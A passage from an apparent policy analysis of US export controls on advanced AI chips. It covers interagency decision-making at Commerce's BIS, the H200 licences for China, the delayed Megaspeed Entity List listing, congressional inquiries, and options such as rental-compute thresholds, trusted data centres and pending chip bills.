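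The other departments can delay a draft, demand changes and argue that BIS should drop it, but they can't force BIS to write one. Under BIS's procedure, the committee that manages the Entity List can only recommend changes to the regulations other than to the list itself. A department that wants a tougher rule therefore has to persuade Commerce or get the President to order it. Commerce also chooses what goes into the first draft and when to submit it, and it can withdraw the draft during the review.

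### The review of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed a memorandum called *America First Trade Policy*. Among other things, he directed the Secretaries of State and Commerce to review the export-control system and recommend, by 1 April, ways to keep America's technological lead, close loopholes and improve enforcement. The White House published a summary of the findings on 3 April but not the full report.

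The review didn't change how the departments vote on the Entity List. CustomsMobile's copy of the procedure, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, showed no amendment since September 2024 when checked in August 2026.

Its effect on policy is harder to judge because trade talks with China soon interfered. Commerce promised in May 2025 to replace the Diffusion Rule. By late July the White House and Commerce were debating whether to replace it at all, according to two unnamed industry sources in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). *Tech curbs?* (Singh, 2025) summarises a Financial Times report that the administration had also told BIS to avoid tougher controls on China. In May BIS had reportedly planned to blacklist more subsidiaries of Chinese chipmakers, but two months later it had not done so, and some officials were frustrated.

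On 29 September 2025, BIS closed a large loophole by extending the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, so a listed Chinese firm could no longer avoid them by buying through a new subsidiary. In November, BIS suspended the change for a year as part of the trade truce with Beijing. State and Commerce had spent months looking for loopholes, but the President's negotiations with China determined whether BIS could keep this one closed.

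### The H200 licences of December 2025

Shortly before that truce, the President's advisers won an argument over selling chips to China. President Trump wanted to discuss Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips there when he met Xi Jinping on 30 October 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told him that the sales would threaten national security, according to current and former officials cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia’s Push to Export AI Chips to China*. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also opposed the sales, as did Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom other officials later accused of blocking tougher controls. The President didn't raise the subject with Xi.

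Less than six weeks later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the older H200 to China. Later in December, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Commerce had sent the licence applications to State, Defense and Energy, which had 30 days to respond. An administration official told Reuters that the review would be thorough and not a formality.

The departments had little room to refuse outright. A department that objected could appeal through the committees, but the final appeal was to the President, who had already announced the result. Officials could still influence the terms, such as which Chinese customers could buy the chips and what those customers had to promise. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Commerce had finished its analysis while the State Department was pressing for tighter conditions.

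When Commerce referred the applications, BIS's published policy was still to presume denial. BIS replaced that policy with case-by-case review on 15 January, roughly when the departments' 30 days were running out. In December, an official who wanted to recommend denial could cite the regulation in support, as the 1995 order requires. A month later, the official had to find a reason specific to the application.

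By May the government had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Outsiders can't tell which departments objected or what conditions they obtained, because the Export Control Reform Act keeps licence applications confidential. In December 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Congress must learn why the administration "did not carefully vet and reject H200 license applications" (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The number of approvals is consistent with his complaint, but it could also mean that departments were following a policy the President had set.

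### The draft rule of February 2026

Commerce's proposed replacement for the Diffusion Rule reached the other departments in late February 2026. Bloomberg and Reuters described a draft with three levels of scrutiny, based on the number of Nvidia GB300 chips. The table converts those numbers into H100s, assuming that each GB300 has a TPP of at least 36,000.

| GB300s | Equivalent in H100s | What the draft would have required |
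|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Up to about 2,300 | A licence with fast approval |
| More than 1,000 but fewer than 200,000 | About 2,300 to 455,000 | Authorisation before applying for a licence, and possible American inspections |
| 200,000 or more | About 455,000 or more | Talks between governments, and investment in the United States |

The Polish data centre in the earlier example, with computing power equal to 60,000 H100s, would have needed about 26,400 GB300s. The Diffusion Rule's standard cap would have blocked it. Under the draft, the company would have had to accept closer scrutiny, but its government would not have had to negotiate, and other Polish buyers' orders would not have counted against it. The Emirati and Saudi approvals of November 2025, for up to 35,000 GB300s each, would have been in the same level.

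The draft combined the Biden administration's worldwide licensing with the bargaining used in the Gulf agreements. Commerce said in early March that it was discussing how to formalise its Gulf approach and that it would not bring back the Diffusion Rule. Companies that had complained about worldwide licences could reasonably have seen little difference between the draft and that rule, since even a buyer of ten chips would have needed approval. Fast approval for small orders could have made this tolerable if BIS had enough staff.

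Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after circulating it. Bloomberg Government reported that the budget office's website listed the interagency review as concluded and the rule as withdrawn, without giving reasons. The entry doesn't show whether another department objected, the White House intervened or Commerce changed its mind. Any supporters of worldwide licensing in other departments had no way to continue with the draft, because only BIS could issue it.

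### Megaspeed and the delayed Entity List additions

The most public disagreement of 2026 concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seem to hold far fewer chips than it imported. It reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. US authorities suspect it of diverting some to China and a former executive of having links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the spying allegation groundless. Megaspeed says there is "no evidence" that it illegally shipped advanced chips to China, according to Financial Express, and that it complies with American export controls.

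BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the case. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) gives this timeline, summarising a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments.

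#### Three reported approvals

By November 2026 Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. Axios reported that President Trump had approved action at least three times that year, in May, in August and on 5 November, against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, resisted each time, according to the report (cited in Hindustan Times, *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*).

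Six unnamed senior sources described to Axios a meeting in the White House Situation Room on 5 November at which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Lutnick over Megaspeed. Rubio, Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also attended. Lutnick appeared to agree to restrictions but wanted to check with the President, so the officials moved to the Oval Office. There Lutnick warned that tighter controls could start a trade war with China. The President telephoned Elon Musk, who sided with the others, and then told them to go ahead. Lutnick reportedly proposed afterwards to come back with some options.

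A Commerce spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but did not immediately comment on the rest.

On 13 November Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, State, Defense and the Trade Representative had supported listing Megaspeed for months. "Commerce has the pen", he said, adding that his deputy had been pushing for the listing all that time. His remarks confirm a prolonged disagreement among the departments, but not Axios's report that Lutnick had delayed after the President gave an order.

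#### Could the other departments have outvoted Commerce?

On paper, State, Defense and the Treasury could have outvoted Commerce if the Treasury was taking part in the case, since they would have had three of the five votes. The Trade Representative has no vote. Without the Treasury, State and Defense could have lost only if Energy had joined Commerce, and even then they could have appealed as far as the President.

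It is unclear whether any department formally proposed Megaspeed or whether the committee voted. If the President really had approved action in May, though, a vote would have added little, because the departments would already have had a decision from the highest level of appeal. BIS still had to draft and publish the entry, and the procedure sets no deadline for that. Bessent's remark about the pen fits this explanation well.

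Commerce had a possible legal reason to wait before blacklisting Megaspeed, since blacklisting a company can alert it to investigators' interest. That reason was weak by 2026, because Singaporean and American officials had already inspected Megaspeed's premises together and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

Relations with China are a better explanation. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. President Trump said that Lutnick may have delayed the Megaspeed decision to avoid escalating tensions with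 China.

The pause was so broad that it looks more like a continuation of the restraint the White House reportedly ordered in 2025 than the result of one secretary's attachment to Nvidia. If so, Lutnick could have believed that he was following the President's general policy while the President was approving an exception to it. If Axios's account is accurate, that defence is hard to sustain after 5 November, because by then the President had heard the warning about a trade war and rejected it.

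#### The listing of 23 November

BIS added Megaspeed and six companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November, 18 days after the meeting that Axios described. A Commerce official said in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) that all six had some link to Megaspeed. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

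Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, argued that adding Megaspeed to the Entity List had "ZERO effect", as quoted in Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). BIS had left out the foreign direct product rule, which it can attach to a listing. McGuire said BIS had applied that rule to every Chinese company it listed over access to AI chips. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so in his view the listing didn't stop anyone from shipping them to Megaspeed.

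Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains why the claim goes too far. The separate foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips covers every destination. The effect depends on the chip:

- An H200 that goes straight from Taiwan to Megaspeed in Singapore is subject to the EAR under the worldwide rule. The listing therefore applies, and BIS will presume denial.
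- A weaker Taiwanese-made chip that the worldwide rule doesn't cover may not be subject to the EAR at all. Megaspeed could still buy it without a licence, which it couldn't have done if BIS had attached the extra rule.

The listing also affected H200s. Without it, Megaspeed would still have needed a licence under the November rule for chips going to its data centres in Singapore or Malaysia, but BIS would have reviewed the application case by case.

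A gap remains, but it is much smaller than McGuire suggested. He thought that either Commerce had made a drafting error or somebody had weakened the listing on purpose. The committee specifies the terms of a listing when the regulations don't already set them, so a third possibility is that the other departments accepted the omission because they thought the worldwide rule was enough.

### Who wrote the November 2026 rule?

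Responsibility for drafting shifted with the remote-access rule. When BIS released it in mid-November, the agency said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Rubio was both national security adviser and Secretary of State, so State and Treasury, two of the departments that had argued with Lutnick over Megaspeed, had close ties to the drafting.

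Agencies regularly take instructions from the White House but normally present the result as their own. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from the rule, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which cites the South China Morning Post. He thought it might point to a breakdown in coordination between the departments. WilmerHale reads the distancing as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule at all.

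The lawyers' reading is more natural, because an agency that was proud of the rule would have had little reason to name other authors. But BIS hasn't explained why it included the sentence, which may just be an accurate account of who did the work.

The sentence doesn't change the rule's legal status, because the Treasury can't amend the export regulations and Kessler issued the 132-page document in his own name. The episode shows that the President can have someone outside Commerce write the text of a rule, but he still needs Commerce's signature.

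The rule's unusual authorship matters more for how it is carried out. BIS has to tell data centres how to count customers, decide when a rented chip is "for" a Chinese company and process the first applications by 17 February 2027. Others wrote the rule, and BIS's own leaders may have opposed it, so the agency could interpret the unclear parts narrowly or approve most applications.

The Treasury has limited means to prevent this. The 1995 order doesn't entitle it to review every application, and it has no vote on appeals. Under the Federal Register text, the Treasury Secretary can require Commerce to put a licensing matter before the department heads on the Export Administration Review Board, and the board may invite him to take part. If State, Defense or Energy shares his view, that department can object, vote and appeal.

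### Questions from Congress in November and December 2026

Members of Congress began examining Nvidia and the Commerce Department in November. On 12 November two senior Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, demanded that Lutnick preserve records of decisions on Nvidia's exports, according to Financial Express. Republican chairmen of House committees asked Kessler and Nvidia's leaders to appear before them. Two House committees interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for 11 hours on 1 December. In his prepared statement he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Meeks said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, without saying that Megaspeed had sent them. According to the Republican majority's summary, Huang didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips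 Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made or why it had stopped the sales.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions for more than nine hours the next day. Meeks concluded that nobody was really in charge of export controls at the company. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared its controls to those of "a video game chip-making company", according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Both men were describing interviews closed to the public, but they belong to opposing parties and largely agreed.

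Nvidia says it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, although Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List and Commerce had sent Nvidia no "is informed" letter about it. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has told Commerce Secretary Lutnick to preserve the department's records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro. He also asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has issued since January 2025.

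The letters weaken the diplomatic argument for delay, because BIS could have told Nvidia privately that it needed a licence to supply Megaspeed, without publicly blacklisting anyone. But a letter to Nvidia would have added little after June 2025, when the company stopped selling to Megaspeed. It would have been more useful in 2024, under the Biden administration, or if BIS had also sent letters to the server makers and resellers that could supply the same chips.

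At a public hearing of Scott's committee on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren alleged that Commerce had cleared Nvidia's exports and "reportedly muzzled investigators" looking into Megaspeed. She suggested that Huang's donation to President Trump's inauguration and Nvidia's pledge towards his White House ballroom might explain the administration's restraint. Her opening statement offered no direct evidence of that link (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Associated Press had earlier quoted an unnamed person familiar with the Commerce investigation who denied that Nvidia had intervened in it.

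Lutnick hasn't yet given his account to the committee. According to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick to testify under oath in Senate probe into Nvidia controversy*, a committee spokesperson said on 2 December that he would answer questions under oath but behind closed doors, an arrangement that members of both parties criticised. A Commerce spokesperson said Lutnick looked forward to explaining BIS's work to uncover diversion. The next day the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify voluntarily at a public hearing on 17 December. Senators can ask him at the hearing whether the End-User Review Committee voted on Megaspeed, and when anyone first told BIS to draft the entry.

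## What an interagency review could change

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a formal interagency review of the AI-chip controls, though officials could be holding one in private. They can change the rules without one. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* described a small group working on the subject in August, and BIS issued the remote-access rule three months later without asking for comments first.

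Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told CNN on 29 November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He also promised more rigorous procedures for selling the next generation of chips, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

Unless BIS acts, the suspended rule on companies at least half owned by Entity List companies will come back into force on 10 January 2027. PolicyRisk gives that date for the end of the suspension, which was recently extended. The trade truce with China expires the same day.

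### The comment period and the first licence decisions

Lawyers disagree about when comments on the November 2026 rule are due. A Legal 500 article gives 18 January 2027, while Morrison Foerster and the National Law Review give 19 January. The sixtieth day after publication is Monday 18 January, which is a federal holiday, so the deadline is probably the 19th. Comments filed the week before would meet either deadline.

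The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, complained in 2025 that the government had written the Diffusion Rule without formally consulting the industry. It called the rule "uninformed by accurate data, market realities, and industry expertise" (SIA (2025)). Companies can make the same complaint about the November rule, but BIS doesn't have to act on it. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule two days before the rule's comment period closed.

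Comments will probably change unclear wording more than the policy itself. For example, data centres with existing Chinese customers need a licence if they provide a "significant volume" of computing power, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define the phrase for this purpose. BIS could define it as more than 12 million TPP.

BIS's first licence decisions may matter more than the comments. Suppose an operator with a large Chinese customer filed a complete application on 1 December. Under the time limits in the 1995 executive order, it would get an answer by 9 January if the departments agreed, and by 23 January if the Operating Committee had to settle a disagreement. A dispute that went to the President would reach him around 1 March, 12 days after the deadline of 17 February, so the operator could miss it even if every official acted on time.

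BIS could fix this by letting operators keep serving existing customers while it considers applications they filed before a cutoff date. Chinese companies would keep their access for a few more weeks, but BIS would have time to examine the customers properly.

### Settings that the government could change without Congress

| Setting | Today | Realistic alternatives | Who favours a change |
|---|---|---|---|
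| Limit on rented computing | 12 million TPP | 6 million, 27 million, or a limit that rises as chips improve | Data-centre operators would gain from a higher limit |
| Higher-risk countries | Five, with case-by-case review | Add countries, remove some, or presume approval for some | Singapore wants "trusted access", and BIS has threatened to add countries that tolerate evasion |
| H200 sales to China | Case-by-case review and a 50% cap | Presumption of denial, a lower cap, or sales of faster chips | Representative Gregory Meeks wanted refusals, and Nvidia has sought wider sales |
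| Trusted data centres | No general scheme | Advance approval for operators that meet security conditions | Operators in the five countries would gain most |
| Model weights | No specific control | A new control entry, or conditions in chip licences | Some supporters of the Diffusion Rule |
| Authority over decisions | Commerce decides disputed licences first and publishes listings | Majority votes, a vote for the Treasury, or publication deadlines | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained about Commerce's control |

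### The rental limit at 6, 12 and 27 million TPP

The table shows how many chips a Chinese company could rent at one site without the operator needing a licence under the data-centre control. The highest figure is close to the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small orders. The last column uses the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model.

| Limit | H200s allowed | B200s allowed | Time to train a model like V3 on the H200s |
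|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million TPP | 378 | 166 | About 10 months |
| 12 million TPP | 757 | 333 | About 5 months |
| 27 million TPP | 1,705 | 750 | About 10 weeks |

At 6 million, a small Chinese company could still run models for customers, but training a competitive one would take so long that rivals would probably overtake it. At 27 million, a company could train several models like V3 in a year, although V3 dates from late 2024 and is well behind today's best models.

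The limit also determines how many applications BIS has to read. Suppose six Chinese companies rent 300, 500, 700, 900, 1,500 and 3,000 H200s at unconnected sites, or 6,900 in all.

| Limit | Rentals that need a licence | H200s in those rentals | Share of all the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million TPP | 5 | 6,600 | 96% |
| 12 million TPP | 3 | 5,400 | 78% |
| 27 million TPP | 1 | 3,000 | 43% |

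Halving the current limit would add two applications but cover only 1,200 more chips. Raising it to 27 million would mean two fewer applications for BIS to review and exempt twice as many chips. The current limit is a reasonable compromise in this example, but the result depends on how many small customers there actually are, which BIS will begin to learn from the first applications.

A limit of 27 million would allow 750 B200s, almost the same as the number of H200s allowed under a limit of 12 million. The B200s would have more than twice the total computing power, which the rule is meant to limit. Because the number of chips would barely change, operators could present the higher limit as a simple update for newer hardware. BIS could reasonably raise the limit to save staff time as chips improve, but not simply to keep the number of chips constant.

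The choice makes no difference to the largest customers. The Blackwell chips that ByteDance reportedly uses in Malaysia total 48 times the highest limit, so its access to them depends on whether BIS approves the licence. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power. It also warns that operators who lose Chinese customers might sell their chips to smugglers. If BIS refuses many licences, more inspections would therefore be needed. The same article reports that Washington is sending new export-control officers to its embassies.

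### Changing the list of higher-risk countries

Before November, sellers needed licences to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule added five countries. The Secretary of Commerce has to consult Marco Rubio before adding more countries but doesn't need his agreement.

India is a plausible addition to the list because smugglers have already sent chips through it. If BIS added India, an Indian company would need a licence for even one H200, while an American cloud provider in Mumbai could receive thousands if its suppliers filed monthly reports. BIS would learn who the Indian buyers were, but smugglers could move to a country not on the list. Each addition would also bring the policy closer to the worldwide licensing that Commerce considered and withdrew in March 2026.

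The current standards for reviewing applications are hard to defend. A&O Shearman reports that BIS presumes approval for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. BIS reviews applications for Singapore case by case. A Singaporean buyer therefore starts from a weaker position than a Vietnamese one, even though Singapore has offered to help American inspectors.

BIS could presume approval for Singapore while keeping it on the list. BIS would still see each buyer's name and could refuse a suspicious one, while honest companies could plan with more confidence. But busy officials might approve front companies too quickly. Presumed approval would work best for countries that share customs records and let American officers visit data centres.

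### Tightening or loosening H200 sales to China

BIS could restore the presumption of denial for the H200. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said after the November rule that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale" to America's "foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). His statement doesn't settle the argument over the H200, which is much slower than the chips Nvidia now sells elsewhere.

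A return to presumed denial would have little immediate effect, because Nvidia had already stopped shipping licensed H200s by mid-November. A new review policy also doesn't cancel existing licences, so BIS would have to suspend or revoke those separately.

It would also create an odd difference between buying and renting chips. BIS would presume denial if a Chinese company wanted to buy 1,000 H200s, but would still decide case by case whether the company could rent them in Japan. BIS could justify the difference if it trusted the Japanese operator to cut off the customer when told to. Otherwise, it would have to tighten the rental standard too.

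A lower cap would be a smaller step. Suppose American customers have received 400,000 H200s and Nvidia has exported 200,000 to China, the most that the present 50% cap allows. If BIS cut the cap to 25%, Nvidia couldn't export any more until American customers had received 800,000. American buyers are moving to newer chips, so the cut would probably end H200 exports to China without a formal ban.

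BIS could also raise the performance ceilings to allow Blackwell chips. Hassett spoke of stricter procedures for the next generation of chips, not a ban on selling them. But if Beijing treated Blackwell chips as it has treated the H200, it would probably let in just enough for training, and the United States would gain little apart from revenue.

### Advance approval for trusted data centres

BIS created an approval programme for data centres in autumn 2024. The Diffusion Rule expanded it, and the November rule removed it. Two narrower arrangements remain, one for approved buyers in the UAE and another for American-owned companies in the five higher-risk countries.

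The simplest new scheme would extend the second arrangement to companies from close allies. A Japanese-owned data centre in Johor needs a licence for its chips, but an American-owned one next door doesn't. BIS could let the Japanese company's suppliers file the same monthly reports. The US would need Japan's help if the company broke the rules, but it has more reason to expect help from Japan than from most governments.

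Local companies would need a stricter scheme. BIS could ask a Malaysian operator to disclose its owners and customers, allow inspections and prove the location of its chips. In return, the operator could receive chips up to an agreed total without applying each time. That would address the Brazilian complaint that American competitors get chips without waiting. It would also give operators a commercial reason to keep better records.

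The scheme would fail if approval took as long as getting several licences. Under the existing procedure for validated end users, every department on the committee has to agree. BIS could avoid this requirement by naming approved companies in a regulation, as it did for the UAE, but then it would need another rule to remove one that misbehaved. Foreign governments would also lobby for their own companies, though published conditions would make it easier to refuse them.

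### Whether to control model weights again

The government deleted its control on model weights only in November, so a quick return is unlikely. If it changed its mind, it couldn't sensibly copy the old entry. The old threshold was 10²⁶ training operations. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 B200s could reach that in about four months:

10,000 × 900 trillion = 9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁸) = about 11 million seconds, or 129 days

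The old figure would therefore cover many more companies as newer chips spread. BIS could raise it or control only models with specified dangerous abilities, such as substantial help with making biological weapons. A test based on abilities would fit the danger better, but BIS would need people who could run it, and companies would disagree about the results.

A simpler option is to attach conditions on model weights to chip licences. The January 2026 rule already does this for Chinese companies that buy H200s and rent out computing power. BIS could approve a large rental in Malaysia only if the Chinese customer promised not to give the resulting model to the armed forces. BIS would find it very hard to check that promise once the weights were in China.

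Neither option would do much against theft, because neither the company nor the thief would be applying for a licence. The Diffusion Rule addressed theft indirectly by requiring secure storage as a condition of its licence exceptions. Security standards for weights that never leave the United States would probably need a different law, because export controls apply to what goes abroad or to foreigners.

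### Changing who decides

President Trump could amend the 1995 executive order so that a majority vote, rather than the Commerce chair, decides disputed license applications. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy could then split two against two, so the order would need a tie-break, such as adding the Treasury as a fifth voter.

A publication deadline would help more than an extra vote, which wouldn't speed things up because Commerce would still control publication. A rule could require BIS to publish an Entity List addition within seven days of a final decision. Under that rule, if Axios's account of the White House meeting on 5 November is right, BIS would have had to list Megaspeed by 12 November, 11 days earlier than it did. If the President's reported approval in May had counted as the final decision, the deadline would have saved about six months.

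The President could also regularly have other departments write major rules, as the Treasury and the National Security Council did in November. That would prevent Commerce from blocking a rule by refusing to draft it. But BIS staff would still have to answer exporters' questions, and they might know less about what an unclear phrase was supposed to mean if they hadn't written it.

### Changes that need an act of Congress

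Only Congress could move BIS out of Commerce, because the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS's powers to the Secretary of Commerce. Congress also sets BIS's budget, and it could pass a law to settle the doubts about BIS's authority over rented computing.

Export controls are also difficult to apply to American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, because nothing is exported when a subsidiary buys chips for a data centre in Virginia, for example. In a letter of 12 November, senators urged Commerce to deal with these subsidiaries, as well as smuggling and remote access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Congress could restrict the purchases directly. Commerce might also use emergency economic powers, as it did in a 2024 proposal to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers.

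Three bills would change the chip controls in other ways.

| Bill | Main terms | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Chips must be able to verify their location before export, and exporters must report suspected diversion or tampering | Introduced in May 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | American customers must get the first chance to buy advanced chips before companies export them to China and other countries of concern | In the Senate's defence bill in October 2025, but left out of the final law that December |
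| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress gets 30 days to review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026, by 42 votes to 2 |

The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would give Commerce 180 days to require location verification. BIS could already make this a condition of individual licences, but a statutory requirement would be harder for a later administration to drop. It would also cover shipments that need no licence, such as chips going to a Polish company. The main objection is the short deadline, which would leave designers little time to make the feature secure.

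BIS already applies part of the GAIN AI Act's idea to H200 sales by requiring certification that the sales won't delay American orders. The bill would write priority for American customers into law, so BIS couldn't remove it by changing a regulation. American buyers would gain most when chips are scarce. Foreign customers could still suffer if companies delayed shipments to prove that no American buyer wanted the chips.

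The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block a sale by passing a resolution in both houses. The President could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house. Even if Congress couldn't block a sale, the administration would have to disclose it to Congress beforehand, so members wouldn't have to learn about 900,000 approvals months afterwards.

Any of these bills that hasn't become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, said on 29 November that he expected bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress, Global Times reports. Neither the Chip Security Act nor the GAIN AI Act would move BIS or give other departments a vote.

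Congress has moved export licensing between departments before. In 1998, after investigations into American companies that had helped China study failed rocket launches, it moved licensing of commercial satellites from Commerce to the State Department. Manufacturers complained for years that slower licensing cost them sales, and in 2013 Congress let the President move most satellites back. Moving BIS could also slow licensing and cost companies sales, and it would disrupt licensing for the many products that have nothing to do with AI.

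### Would more departments make better decisions?

The argument for involving more departments is that they notice different dangers. Defense may know that a buyer works for the Chinese military, while the Treasury may recognise its bank accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five departments would wrongly approve 20% of dangerous sales and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

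| Who decides | Dangerous sales approved | Safe sales refused |
|---|---|---|
| One department | 20% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 6% | 1% |
| All five must agree to approve | 0.03% | 41% |

A majority vote reduces both mistaken approvals and mistaken denials. Giving every department a veto stops nearly all the dangerous sales but also blocks two-fifths of the safe ones. That might be acceptable for a few very large shipments to China, but it would be a poor way to handle chips for a Malaysian university.

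Extra votes would help less in practice because the departments share much of their intelligence and all work for the same President. A fifth vote would have made little difference to the H200 sales he announced in December 2025.

The argument for involving fewer departments is that licensing would be faster and more predictable. In 2010 Robert Gates, then Defense Secretary, proposed a single licensing agency. He complained that a British transport plane had been stuck in Australia for hours because the Australians needed American permission to repair it. Congress never created the agency, but his proposal is good evidence that the argument doesn't come only from businesses, since he ran the department that usually wants the tightest controls.

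But the Megaspeed case shows that one department can also cause delay. Majority voting with firm deadlines for the vote and publication would probably have produced a faster decision there. Small, routine shipments could stay with BIS alone, which would leave the other departments more time for the large ones.

Companies would still face some uncertainty under any voting system. When President Trump threatened on 20 November to penalise companies that build data centres abroad, he gave no details and said he hadn't yet briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes.
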